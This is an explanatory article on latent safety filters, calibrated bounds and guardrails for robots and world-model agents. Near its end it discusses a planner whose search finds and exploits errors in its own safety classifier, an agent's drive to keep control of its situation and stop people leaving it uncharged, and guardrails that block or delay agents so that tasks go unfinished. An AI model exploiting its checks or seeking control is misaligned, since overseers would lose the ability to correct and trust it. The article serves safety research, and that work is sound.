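A measured error reveals a mistake only after the robot has acted on it. In the slippery zone, the robot still had room to turn when the error appeared, but the error can also appear too late, as with the cart from the beginning. Suppose a wet floor halves the cart's braking, from 2 m/s every second to 1, but the model has learned only about dry floors. While the cart coasts at 3 m/s, the model's predictions are exactly right. The measured error is zero, so the radius shrinks and the filter allows for less error. At 2.5 m from the wall the filter brakes, which would be early enough on a dry floor. The error appears only after braking starts, when the cart needs 4.5 m to stop, and it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

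This error concerns the fallback policy's actions, and the robot can't observe it while the nominal policy is in control. It matters more than most errors because the argument for filtering one action at a time depends on what the fallback can do. A short brake test far from the wall would reveal the error, but the experiments didn't include such tests. For a bag of sweets, it isn't obvious what a harmless test would be.

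Comparing the predicted and observed latent states misses two further kinds of error. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar scene to a familiar one, the two states may match although both are wrong. If the latent state omits a hazard, that hazard can't create a difference between them. The search for the lowest value also depends on the learned V. It helps if V is roughly right and the predicted state is a little off, because the ball then includes states that V correctly marks as dangerous. If V is too high throughout the region, every point in the ball looks safe.

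UNISafe, by contrast, learns during training to avoid unfamiliar regions, so it can turn back before any error has occurred. In the cart example, though, its ensemble's predictions would probably have agreed on a dry floor, because the cart's position, speed and braking command were all familiar. A filter could use both signals, one to avoid situations outside the model's training data and the other to detect when a familiar situation unfolds differently than predicted. The Stanford comparison didn't include this combination, but the stalled arm in the vase task suggests that adding a second reason to intervene would leave more tasks unfinished.

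## What can be guaranteed?

In classical reachability analysis, a filtered robot that starts outside the unsafe set provably never reaches a failure state. The proof depends on four assumptions, and a latent safety filter meets none of them exactly.

| The classical proof assumes | A latent filter has instead |
|---|---|
| The true state, such as positions and speeds | A latent state that omits some information |
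| The true equations of motion, with a known limit on disturbances | A transition model learned from recordings |
| An exact failure set | A classifier trained on labelled examples |
| An exact safety value | A discounted value that a neural network approximates |

Researchers who build these filters acknowledge the gap. *When World Models Lie* states that its adaptive filter "does not provide formal safety guarantees". *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes latent-space reachability analysis as effective in practice but without guarantees for the real system.

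Two lines of work try to recover part of the guarantee. Transfer proofs establish how much of a certificate on the latent state carries over to the physical robot. Statistical bounds put an upper limit on how often a particular kind of error occurs, but don't rule it out.

### The margin for model error

A valid barrier on the latent state shows only that the imagined robot stays safe, because the barrier rule concerns the next latent state that the model predicts. The real next latent state, which the encoder computes after the robot has moved, is usually a little different. Let η be the largest such difference over all the states under consideration, and let L be the steepest slope of the barrier h. The real value of h is then at most Lη below the predicted one, so Lutkus and colleagues obtain a weaker rule for the real system:

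h(z′) ≥ (1 − κ) h(z) − Lη

Suppose L = 1, η = 0.05 and κ = 0.5, and the robot is at the edge of the certified region, where h = 0. In the worst case, h falls to −0.05 after one step, −0.075 after two and −0.0875 after three. It never falls below −0.1, because at that point the barrier rule raises h by 0.05 per step, as much as the model error can lower it. In general, h never falls below −Lη/κ. A smaller κ lets h fall further because the robot recovers more slowly. With κ = 0.1, the limit would be −0.5.

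Lutkus and colleagues illustrate the margin with two simulated cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six numbers, a position and a heading for each car. The latent state has three, the cars' relative position and the heading of the controlled car. A disturbance that the model leaves out pushes the cars together at up to 1 unit per second. The barrier is the distance between the cars minus a threshold. The simulation runs in continuous time, where κ is a rate per second and can exceed 1. With κ = 2, the margin is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so they raise the threshold from 4.5 to 5. The controlled car then reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other car.

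This is a favourable case because the researchers wrote the encoder and the latent dynamics by hand and could prove that the wheels are strong enough to satisfy the rule wherever the car might be. A learned barrier comes without that assurance, so someone has to verify it, which the researchers note takes a lot of computation.

An experiment by Lutkus and colleagues with a learned encoder shows how large the margin can become. The task was balancing a pole on a cart rather than avoiding a failure, but the margin contains the same product Lη. The model error η was only about 0.018, but the certificate's steepest slope L was 25.6, and the resulting margin of 3.13 took up nearly half of the range in which the theorem applied, which ended at 6.71. These numbers are estimates from sampled states, so Lutkus and colleagues do not claim a rigorous verification. The margin would also be large for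 the usual latent safety value, which drops from nearly 1 to nearly −1 within a thin layer and so has a very large L there.

η is also the worst-case error, whereas developers usually report the average. If a model's error is 1 when a bag tips over and at most 0.01 otherwise, then η is 1.

### The margin for what the encoder merges

A bound on h(z) does not by itself bound the safety of the physical robot, because many physical states share one latent state. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) measure this gap with the fiber defect in *Latent Safety Filters*. In each fiber, the set of physical states that share a latent state, they choose a reference state. The defect D is the largest drop in true safety from the reference state to any other state in the fiber that the robot can reach.

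Suppose the latent state cannot distinguish pans whose temperatures are within 20 degrees of each other. A pan's true safety is the number of degrees it is below the 72°C limit, divided by 100, and the coolest pan in each fiber is the reference. If a fiber contains pans from 50°C to 70°C, true safety is 0.22 for the reference and 0.02 for the hottest pan, so the defect is 0.2.

The barrier must not exceed true safety at the reference state. If it meets this condition, then true safety is at least h(z) − D at every moment, and the two margins add up:

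true safety ≥ −(Lη/κ + D)

With the numbers above, this gives −(0.1 + 0.2) = −0.3, which means a pan 30 degrees over the limit. Choosing the hottest pan as the reference would make the defect zero, but the barrier would then have to be 0.2 lower, and the guarantee would be the same.

The developer can turn the bound into a safety guarantee by having the filter enforce the rule on h(z) − 0.3 instead of h(z). Even with model error, h(z) then stays at or above 0.2, so true safety stays at or above 0 even with the fiber defect.

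The developer has to verify this raised barrier again. At the new edge, where h = 0.3, the original rule allowed h to fall to 0.15 in one step, but the raised rule allows no decrease. The raised barrier is therefore valid only if the robot has an action that keeps h from falling in every state along that edge. If h never exceeds 0.3, no states remain in which the filter would let the robot work.

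### When no certificate can exist

The calculation requires a finite defect. Mootz and colleagues construct a system in which it is infinite. In a discrete-time version, the system has a visible quantity p and a hidden quantity q:

p′ = p + a

q′ = 1.5q

The encoder keeps only p, so z = p, and the transition model z′ = z + a is exact. True safety is 1 − p − 0.5q. Suppose the policy does nothing, so p stays at 0. True safety then stays at 1 if q starts at 0, but if q starts at 0.1, it is negative by the eighth step, reaches −1.9 at the tenth and keeps falling.

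The latent states and actions are identical in the two runs. The barrier 1 − z equals 1 throughout and satisfies the barrier rule for every κ, and the measured prediction error is zero. Any monitor that uses only the latent states and actions, even their entire history, gives the same output in both runs, so it can't detect the failure. A certificate also fails, because it would have to assign z = 0 a single number no greater than the true safety of any reachable state in the fiber. No such number exists, since true safety there has no lower limit.

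Toso and colleagues' proof shows how training can produce such an encoder. The impossibility result implies that developers then have to change the encoder, because a better barrier, monitor or threshold will not help.

Three properties together make the system hopeless. The hidden quantity never shows up in the latent state, it grows, and it can reduce safety without limit. If any of these is missing, the outlook improves:

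| What the encoder omits | Can a certificate exist? |
|---|---|
| Something with no effect on safety, such as the colour of the table | Yes, at no cost |
| Something that settles down by itself, such as a swinging load that friction slows | Yes, with a finite margin |
| Something that grows but shows up in later latent states | Possibly, because a filter with memory could estimate it |
| Something that grows unseen but can do only limited harm, such as a leak from a one-litre bottle | Yes, if the filter keeps enough margin in what it can see |
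| Something that grows unseen and can reduce safety without limit | No |

In practice, a hidden quantity q can be difficult to estimate from later latent states z. If q changes z by only 0.01q per step, the filter can recover q by dividing the unexplained change in z by 0.01, but this also multiplies every error by 100. A disturbance of 0.02 in z would then be mistaken for a q of 2.

Control theorists call a system detectable if everything that the measurements never reveal dies out by itself. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove that a continuous certificate with a finite margin is possible if and only if true safety doesn't depend on any hidden quantity that grows, which is a weaker condition than detectability. The proof assumes, among other things, that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that every hidden quantity either grows or shrinks. A developer who knows the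 equations can check the condition with a short matrix calculation before training a policy or a barrier. For nonlinear systems, which include practically every robot that handles objects, the researchers prove only that the defect is finite if the hidden part always contracts.

A finite defect may still be too large. In one simulation, the barrier's value stayed at 0.5 while the hidden quantity settled towards a steady level, which was higher for slower decay rates. At a decay rate of 0.8, the true safety value never fell below 0.1. At a decay rate of 0.5, it fell to zero, and at lower rates the system became unsafe even though the hidden quantity was stable.

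Another example uses a controller that balances a pole on a cart by observing only the pole's angle and turning speed. The cart must stay on a 4 m track, but its position is hidden. Two simulated runs began with the pole leaning by the same 0.1 radians but with the carts at different positions and speeds. The latent states were identical throughout, yet the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8.

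### Measuring the margins

Mootz and colleagues then estimated both margins for 60 learned encoders of the same cart and pole. Each encoder compressed four numbers (the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole) into two. For half of them, an extra term in the training loss rewarded encoders from which the cart's position could be recovered. True safety was 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end.

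| Measure | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the recovered cart position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders with room left after both margins | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The model error was, if anything, larger for the better encoders, so selecting encoders by prediction error alone might have led to the wrong choice. The extra term worked much better here than in the maze, where adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped. But here the encoder received the cart's position directly and did not have to extract it from an image.

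The last row depends on the barrier rate, which was 4 per second. At 1 per second, the margin for model error is four times as large, and only 3 of the 30 better encoders had room left.

The table leaves out one encoder from the first group because its controller let the cart leave the track. The controllers for the other 59 encoders kept the cart on the track in every test, so the last row measures what one can hope to prove about an encoder, not how safely the robot behaves. In the failed run, the barrier's value was still 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track.

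These estimates aren't guarantees, because they come from sampled runs. They also require the true state, which is available in a simulator but not for the contents of a bag. The theory assumes an encoder without memory, but many latent filters use recurrent models, which have memory. Neither Lutkus and colleagues nor Mootz and colleagues have applied their theory to a world model that works from camera images.

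Harms such as spills are also an obstacle because the fiber defect requires a graded measure of true safety, and a spill usually has only a yes-or-no label. Mootz and colleagues point out in their work on overlap that, with such labels, the defect is 1 if even one fiber contains both a safe and a hazardous case. The defect then cannot distinguish a slightly flawed encoder from a useless one.

### Bounds from labelled hazards

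Conformal calibration requires only the labels, and the work on overlap uses it to bound the risk of a robot's next step. Suppose the robot is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback policy can keep it safe, and the nominal policy proposes a hazardous action. With a permitted miss rate δ of 2%, the filter accepts that action with a probability of at most 2%. If the filter rejects it, the fallback policy takes over and keeps the robot in a recoverable state. The probability that one step takes the robot out of the recoverable states is therefore at most 2%.

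The bound requires deterministic dynamics and a fallback policy that really works. The developer must also freeze the encoder and classifier before using the calibration hazards. Because the bound doesn't require either to be accurate, it is much easier to apply than a transfer proof, but it guarantees less.

The 2% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The maze filters used 598 calibration hazards. Conformal calibration implies that about 35% of sets of that size would produce a filter with a true miss rate above 2%, though few would produce one above 3%.

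The bound also covers only one step. If a nominal policy proposes 20 hazardous actions during a task and the filter misses each independently with probability 2%, at least one gets through with probability 33%. The bound covers hazards as a group, which is how the filter in the maze could accept 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The calibration hazards came from random actions, but the filter has to check actions proposed by a planner. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to a planner's actions for future work.

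### Planning inside calibrated tubes

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, bound the errors of a whole planned sequence. Their system doesn't filter another policy's actions. It plans the robot's movements itself and allows for the model's errors while doing so. It works as follows:

1. It trains a joint-embedding world model on images. The latent state is small, with 24 numbers for the rope task below, and includes the latest change in the encoding, so that it reflects speed.
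2. A second network estimates the shape of the likely prediction error for each latent state and action. Conformal calibration on held-out transitions then sets the size of that error region.
3. A classifier learns to recognise forbidden states from labelled images, and a separate conformal calibration sets its threshold.
4. The planner computes a sequence of actions together with a tube around the predicted path. The tube contains every latent state that the robot could reach if each prediction error stayed within its region.
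5. It accepts only plans whose entire tube lies in the permitted region and close to the calibration data.

The planner also chooses how the robot will correct deviations from the path, which keeps the tube narrow. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.1. Without corrections, the errors could add up to 1 after ten steps. If the corrections halve the existing deviation at every step, the deviation stays below 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2.

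The accompanying theorem guarantees that the robot stays inside the tube for the whole sequence with probability at least 1 − δ. The method divides δ among the steps. For a 10% failure probability over ten steps, each step gets 1%, which requires at least 99 held-out transitions.

The theorem doesn't cover the classifier, whose errors are calibrated separately. A robot could stay inside its tube and still cause harm because the classifier had marked a forbidden state as permitted. The proof also assumes that the planner's corrections work as computed, although the planner approximates the learned dynamics as linear around the planned path.

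Nath and colleagues tested the planner in three simulated tasks with about 35 random starts and goals each. In Reacher, an arm with two joints had to reach a target while keeping its second joint within a narrow range of angles. In Cube, a robot had to carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. In Rope, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. Each cell gives the share of runs that satisfied the constraint, followed by the share that also reached the goal.

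| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tubes | 100%, 100% | 94%, 94% | 100%, 89% |
| Same planner without tubes | 100%, 97% | 31%, 28% | 69%, 61% |
| Latent safety filter | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 37%, 37% |
| Planner without constraints | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 54%, 54% |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most informative because they use the same planner, model and classifier. In Cube and Rope, allowing for prediction errors prevented most of the violations that occurred when the planner treated its predictions as exact. The latent safety filter did no better than the unconstrained planner in these two tasks. However, the researchers implemented this baseline themselves, using Nakamura and colleagues' method, and they report that its value function failed to distinguish safe from unsafe states in the rope task. The method has worked much better elsewhere,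 so the zero for Cube may reflect unsuccessful training.

Even a perfect record over 35 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of about 8%. An engineer could also have written all three constraints as formulas, and the researchers labelled the training images with the simulator's known constraint. The tests therefore show that the tubes handle errors in the learned model, but not that the method can prevent a spill.

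The researchers also moved a rope with two real arms, but used the planner without tubes or constraints. Speed may be one obstacle to testing the full method on real arms. It took 0.65 seconds per step in the simulated rope task, whose recordings contain 20 steps per second. That delay would be acceptable for a rope that stays still between steps, but not for a falling bag.

### What the adaptive filter's theorem bounds

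The filter in *When World Models Lie*, which searches for the lowest safety value within an error radius around the predicted state, also comes with a theorem. It limits the share of steps at which the real prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the simulated arm experiment and a run of 100 steps, the limit has three parts:

- 0.20, the miss rate permitted for the radius that adapts during the run
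- 0.10, the share of steps in a recording that may exceed the fixed cap on the radius
- 0.17, an allowance for the time the method needs to adapt, which is (0.8 + 0.05)/(100 × 0.05)

The total is 0.47, so with 95% confidence the error exceeds the radius in at most 47 of the 100 steps. The adaptation term shrinks as the run gets longer, so the limit falls to about 32% for 1,000 steps, but never below 30%. For runs shorter than 25 steps, the three parts add up to almost 100% or more, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing. The settings on the real arm were looser and give a limit of 62% for 100 steps, with 75% confidence.

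The theorem bounds prediction errors, not harm. It would allow 47 consecutive steps with errors beyond the radius, and the vase could tip over during one of them. Many errors beyond the radius are harmless, but a wrong safety value can cause the filter to make a wrong decision even when the prediction error is small. The filter's test results are much better than one would expect from the theorem alone, so the case for using it depends on them.

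Capping the radius also adds an assumption to the guarantee. Without the cap, the adaptive technique needs no assumption about the data, because it can make the radius infinite after a series of large errors. The cap is calibrated on recordings, so with it the theorem holds only if the new run resembles those recordings.

### When deployment differs from calibration

Every statistical bound in this section depends on new examples resembling the calibration data. Formally, the examples must be exchangeable, which means that nobody could tell from the scores alone which one is new. A change of lighting, a heavier bag or a slippery floor can violate this condition. Developers can prepare for some of these changes by including them in the calibration data.

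The filter itself is another source of change, and it is harder to prepare for. When it intervenes, it takes the robot to places the nominal policy would not have reached, which may be rare in the calibration recordings. *When World Models Lie* acknowledges that its assumption can fail if those recordings contain no recovery actions. The calibration data for the tube planner came from randomised runs with varied starts and goals. But the planner chooses the actions that the model predicts will work best, and those predictions may be too optimistic. Keeping the tube close to the calibration data reduces this problem but does not remove it.

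The filter can also change the mix of hazards. Suppose that out of 100 hazardous proposals in the calibration data, 93 concern walls and 7 concern blocks, and that the filter misses 1% of the wall hazards and 15% of the block hazards. The overall miss rate is then just under 2%. Once the filter is running, it keeps the robot away from walls, so the policy proposes only 13 wall hazards for every 7 block hazards. The filter is no worse at recognising either kind, but its overall miss rate is now about 6%.

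The calibrated filters in Kim and colleagues' rice experiment stayed close to their permitted miss rate, but that test avoided most of these problems. The calibration spills came from the same policy and the same kind of bottle as the test runs, and the filter stopped the arm when it detected danger, so the robot didn't have to continue from an unfamiliar position.

Collecting new calibration data with the filter switched on would help, but recalibrating the threshold changes when the filter intervenes, which changes the data again. A developer can avoid this problem by freezing the whole system, including its policy and threshold, and counting failures in fresh runs. If 59 independent runs contain no failures, the true failure rate under those conditions is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without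 a failure.

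## Could such constraints keep more general world-model agents safe?

The experiments described so far involve one robot, a few tasks and a harm chosen in advance. Some researchers want to build agents that plan many different tasks in one large learned model. A language-model agent can be given a written rule, even if it follows the rule unreliably, but an agent that plans over latent states may not understand language at all, so its constraints have to be part of the planning. None of the latent filters described so far has run on such an agent. The case for using them there rests on proposals and a few language-model experiments whose results apply only in part.

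### Guardrail costs

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that uses a world model to predict the latent states that would follow from a sequence of actions, then searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. Part of that cost, the intrinsic cost, measures the agent's "discomfort" as a single number. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded rules among the things that raise it. A separate trainable module, the critic, predicts the intrinsic cost further ahead. The function that computes the intrinsic cost must stay fixed, so that learning can't corrupt it.

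In later talks, LeCun gives safety its own term. At MIT, LeCun (2023) defined the guardrail objective as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture at Brown University, applies guardrail costs to every predicted step and the task cost to the final state. The lecture also sketches planning on several levels, each with its own guardrails. For a trip from New York to Paris, the upper level plans to go to the airport, and the level below plans the walk down to the street and the taxi ride.

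A guardrail cost resembles a margin function with its sign flipped, and the critic roughly corresponds to the safety value V. The critic matters because guardrail costs on predicted steps detect only failures within the planning horizon. For example, the cart that is 2 m from a wall and moving at 3 m/s can no longer stop in time, but a planner that looked ahead five steps of 0.1 s would predict a coasting cart 0.5 m from the wall and find no violation. LeCun recommends planning over reinforcement learning, which he would use only to correct the world model or the critic, so in his design the critic has to predict when a failure has become unavoidable.

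The proposal also doesn't specify how the costs combine. If the planner adds them up, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a violation, as with the penalty for toppled blocks. Making the guardrails hard constraints prevents this, but the planner may then find no permitted plan. Keeping the cost function fixed creates another problem if the encoder continues to learn, because the same latent vector may come to represent a different situation but still get the same cost.

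At Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". An advantage of this design is that a guardrail cost would apply to every plan, including plans for tasks that nobody anticipated. But this argument rests on the architecture, and the 2026 lecture reports no test of a guardrail cost. In the lecture's diagram of robot planning with DINO-WM, the only cost is the distance between the predicted final state and the target.

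### Proofs, and people as part of the system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) requires more than a cost function. Its approach combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

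In a latent safety filter, the learned transition model and failure classifier correspond to the first two parts. Nothing corresponds to the verifier, because the filter's safety value is itself an approximation. Nath and colleagues' planner with calibrated tubes comes closest, since it gives a calibrated probability that the robot will stay within its predicted range.

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes extending safety filters to generative AI. The paper distinguishes human values, which an AI system should optimise, from human needs, which are constraints it must never violate. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends putting "a bowl" in the microwave, the child may use a metal one. The sentence is harmless in itself but can lead to a harmful state a few steps later, so a filter should change it to specify a microwave-safe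 bowl.

In this formulation, the chatbot's latent state is its encoding of the conversation, its action is the next utterance, and the person's response is part of the dynamics. Bajcsy and Fisac want safety to hold for any conceivable human behaviour, much as the classical analysis of two aircraft treats the other pilot as an opponent. They acknowledge that this pessimism has made automated systems overly cautious, and hope generative models of human behaviour will narrow the range of responses a filter must consider. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

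### A safety value on a language model's latent state

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, carried out part of that plan by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate the safety value from text and to act as the fallback policy. They used the discounted safety Bellman equation, with the language model's encoding of the recent text as the latent state. During training, a simulator supplied the next state and the true margin, so the method uses neither a learned transition model nor a learned failure classifier, two main sources of error in latent filters for robots.

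In the first test, the model steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the car's position, heading and surroundings. At each step it chose to go left, right or straight. The margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The table shows the results when each policy drove the whole way itself, without supervising another policy.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
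|---|---|---|
| Safety policy given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues' safety policy, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The small model performed nearly as well as the version given the true state, so it evidently extracted most of the relevant information from the text. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is weak evidence about current models, which are more capable.

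The monitor was too permissive. It accepted 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could still recover, but also 44% of those from which the fallback policy failed. Its F1 score of 0.99 for judging states does not reflect this weakness. Such errors would be more dangerous in a filter whose transition model was also learned.

Pandya and colleagues then used the model as a filter for three other language models without retraining it. It raised the success rate of all three more than any rival did. One rival was a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier for language models, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. When it detected danger, it stopped the simulation, which has no equivalent for a real car at speed. It therefore had the fewest failures but completed no more drives than the unfiltered models. Adding a recovery policy barely helped,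 even one that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, because the classifier's warnings came too late for it to recover.

Two further tests did not involve direct control. In a shopping task, the agent had to get a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. The safety model and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the original small model with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the models. In the other test, the safety model gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The share of runs with a crash or other failure fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, it fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. However, the researchers told the safety model which manoeuvre was correct, so it only had to choose persuasive words.

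These results are evidence that reachability analysis can work on a representation other than camera images. All three settings were simulated and had margins that an engineer could write as a formula. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator with reliable signals of harm, which many domains lack, and that each filter has one fixed specification.

### Forecasts of harm in words

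Other guardrails for language-model agents predict consequences without computing a safety value. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar to the robot filters. It tracks an agent's actions with a recurrent state-space model and uses the predicted latent state to estimate the immediate hazard and the risk accumulated so far. More often, a second language model predicts the consequences in text.

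Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the approach with written forecasts on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. The strictest design uses a forecast to check each eligible action before the agent can carry it out, and the agent must revise any action the check blocks. The arrows in the table show the change from no forecast to this design. The office scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of household runs that were both successful and confirmed safe.

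| Agent | Safety, office tasks | Completion, office tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made all four agents safer on the office tasks but helped only one on the household tasks. It also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) on the office tasks and three times as many on the household tasks.

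Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text. With Qwen, the safety score was 3.5 points higher than with real forecasts, and completion was 10.5 points lower. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from blocking and delaying the agent, whatever the forecast contains. When they inverted the forecasts, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7, because the agent did almost nothing and so broke few rules.

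These experiments show that a filter for a general agent needs a control experiment of this kind and a measure of task completion. They don't test latent filters, because their forecasts are text and they have no value function that accounts for the point of no return.

### Harms that nobody labelled

A failure classifier covers the harms in its training data and those that look similar. A developer can list the likely failures of an arm that lifts bags, but no list would be complete for an agent that cooks, drives and shops. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed training set. It proposes a model that keeps adapting to its surroundings, but adaptation would change the latent state that the classifier and its calibration depend on.

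One reply is to stop relying on a fixed list of harms. UNISafe treats unfamiliar predictions as failures, and AnySafe lets users specify a new constraint with an image, though the constraint must be similar to the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more general guardrail called a "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probability that an action will cause harm. It would raise a warning if that probability crossed a threshold or if the action could plausibly be harmful under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. This would cover harms that nobody had labelled, provided the model could recognise them. This is still a proposal, and the available evidence suggests caution. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail for agents that operate computers, was limited by the quality of its model's reasoning and of the written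 safety policy.

### A planner that finds the classifier's mistakes

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that fixing a cost does not make it safe. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests drives such as pleasure at the joy of nearby humans. Byrnes supposes developers would label video frames for human joy, train a classifier on them, freeze it and build it into the cost. An agent searching for the best score might then make films with odd textures that the classifier rates as extremely happy people. The critic could make similar errors about plans unlike anything in its experience. Byrnes calls the problem adversarial because the agent's own search leads it to these errors.

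Search can make a rare classifier error likely to affect the chosen plan. Suppose one in 10,000 candidate plans is harmful but looks safe to the classifier and better than every other plan. A policy that proposes a single plan would almost never propose one of these. A planner that compares 10,000 random candidates would find at least one 63% of the time, and would then choose a harmful plan. Calibrating the classifier on ordinary proposals would not reveal this risk.

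Byrnes has not tested his argument experimentally, and he has to guess how LeCun would implement the intrinsic cost because LeCun's paper describes it only briefly. Small-scale evidence is consistent with his argument. In Nath and colleagues' cube task, the planner broke the constraint far more often when it made no allowance for errors in its learned model. Ordinary prediction errors could explain some of that gap, though, even if the planner did not seek out the model's mistakes.

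A separate safety filter is less exposed to optimization that exploits its errors than a guardrail cost inside the planner, because a nominal policy trained without the filter hasn't been optimized to get past it. This protection weakens if developers train the policy with the filter on, or if a capable agent keeps trying alternatives after each refusal. The fallback policy is exposed either way, because its training favors the actions that the learned value function scores as safest, even when those scores are wrong.

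Developers can also restrict the search to familiar states, as UNISafe and the tube planner do. This works for a robot with a narrow job, but it would limit a general agent more, because much of that agent's value would come from plans that nobody has tried. Nobody has shown how to tell a good unfamiliar plan from one that exploits an error in the world model.

Byrnes also objects to the built-in drives. An agent that avoids "hunger", meaning a low battery, has a reason to stop people from leaving it uncharged. He argues that removing that drive would not be enough, because an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps control of its situation. A guardrail against this would need a margin function for gaining undue control, and undue control is much harder to label than a spill.

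### Constraints that conflict

A general agent would need many constraints, and it might be able to satisfy each one separately but not all of them at once. Suppose the cart is 3 m from the wall, moving at 3 m/s, with a truck 1 m behind it at the same speed. The cart needs 2.25 m to stop, so it can avoid the wall. If there were no wall, it could avoid the truck by rolling on. But the truck slows by at most 1 m/s each second, so it needs 4.5 m to stop and would pass the wall's position even if it braked at once. The cart will hit the wall or the truck will hit the cart, although two separate filters would each classify failure as avoidable.

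Reachability analysis can handle conflicting constraints by combining them before computing the safety value. The margin becomes the lowest of the separate margins, and the resulting unsafe set includes the states where the constraints conflict. A filter with an accurate value would then slow the cart before it was trapped. However, each new constraint requires a new safety value, unless the filter uses a general one like AnySafe's. Someone must also decide in advance which constraint the agent should break first if it is already trapped. Refusing to act is not a neutral choice, as Pandya and colleagues' car shows.

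More constraints also mean more false alarms. If a guardrail checked ten interpretations of safety and each wrongly rejected 10% of harmless actions independently, only 35% of harmless actions would pass all ten. This was already a problem in the robot experiments, where filters for a single kind of collision left most Safe Wipe tasks unfinished. I know of no principled limit on how many learned constraints a planner can handle.

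### Harm beyond the horizon

Some harms take far longer to develop than any imagined sequence, and discounting can keep them from showing up in the safety value. Risks are hard to predict even a few actions ahead. Several of Zhao and colleagues' seven forecasting models missed many more risky steps after the first step, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most steps were harmless. *SafePred* reports that predictive guardrails still recognise long-term risks better than guardrails that react only to the present action.

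Accurately predicting the next step is not enough to keep an agent safe either. Zhao and colleagues let Qwen's guardrail try each candidate action in a copy of the environment instead of forecasting the result. The safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 when the guardrail used forecasts, and violations still occurred later in the tasks.

LeCun's answer is a hierarchy of models in which lower levels predict the near future in detail and higher levels predict further ahead with less detail. This is reasonable for choosing between trains and planes. But a higher level may omit a small hazard, and a guardrail at that level could not detect it. The 2026 lecture gives no evidence about whether this would happen.

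### Proofs about a model

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that a proof about a world model is no better than the model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather work out directly which threats to worry about. Dickson (2024) adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbols and rules from which to derive such proofs.

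A commenter on Dickson's post replies that it criticises a stronger claim than its targets make. Proving arbitrary DNA safe might require simulating whole human bodies for years, the commenter argues, but the actual proposal was to check narrower questions. This is a fair defence where a narrow question is enough, but it is weaker for agents that deal with people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's authors, asks how anyone could soundly model human psychology.

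Transfer proofs answer part of the objection, because they convert a known model error and a known loss of information into a safety margin. The impossibility result confirms the rest of it. For a general agent, nobody knows how to measure the model error or the information loss. A proof would still have some use, because developers would have to state their assumptions about the world, and others could then test them.

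### Use outside the laboratory

The latent safety filters described in earlier sections ran in simulators and on laboratory robots. None of that work reports a commercial robot or vehicle that relies on one. Companies don't publish all their control software, so one could be using these filters without announcing it, but there is no public record of field performance for judging their reliability.

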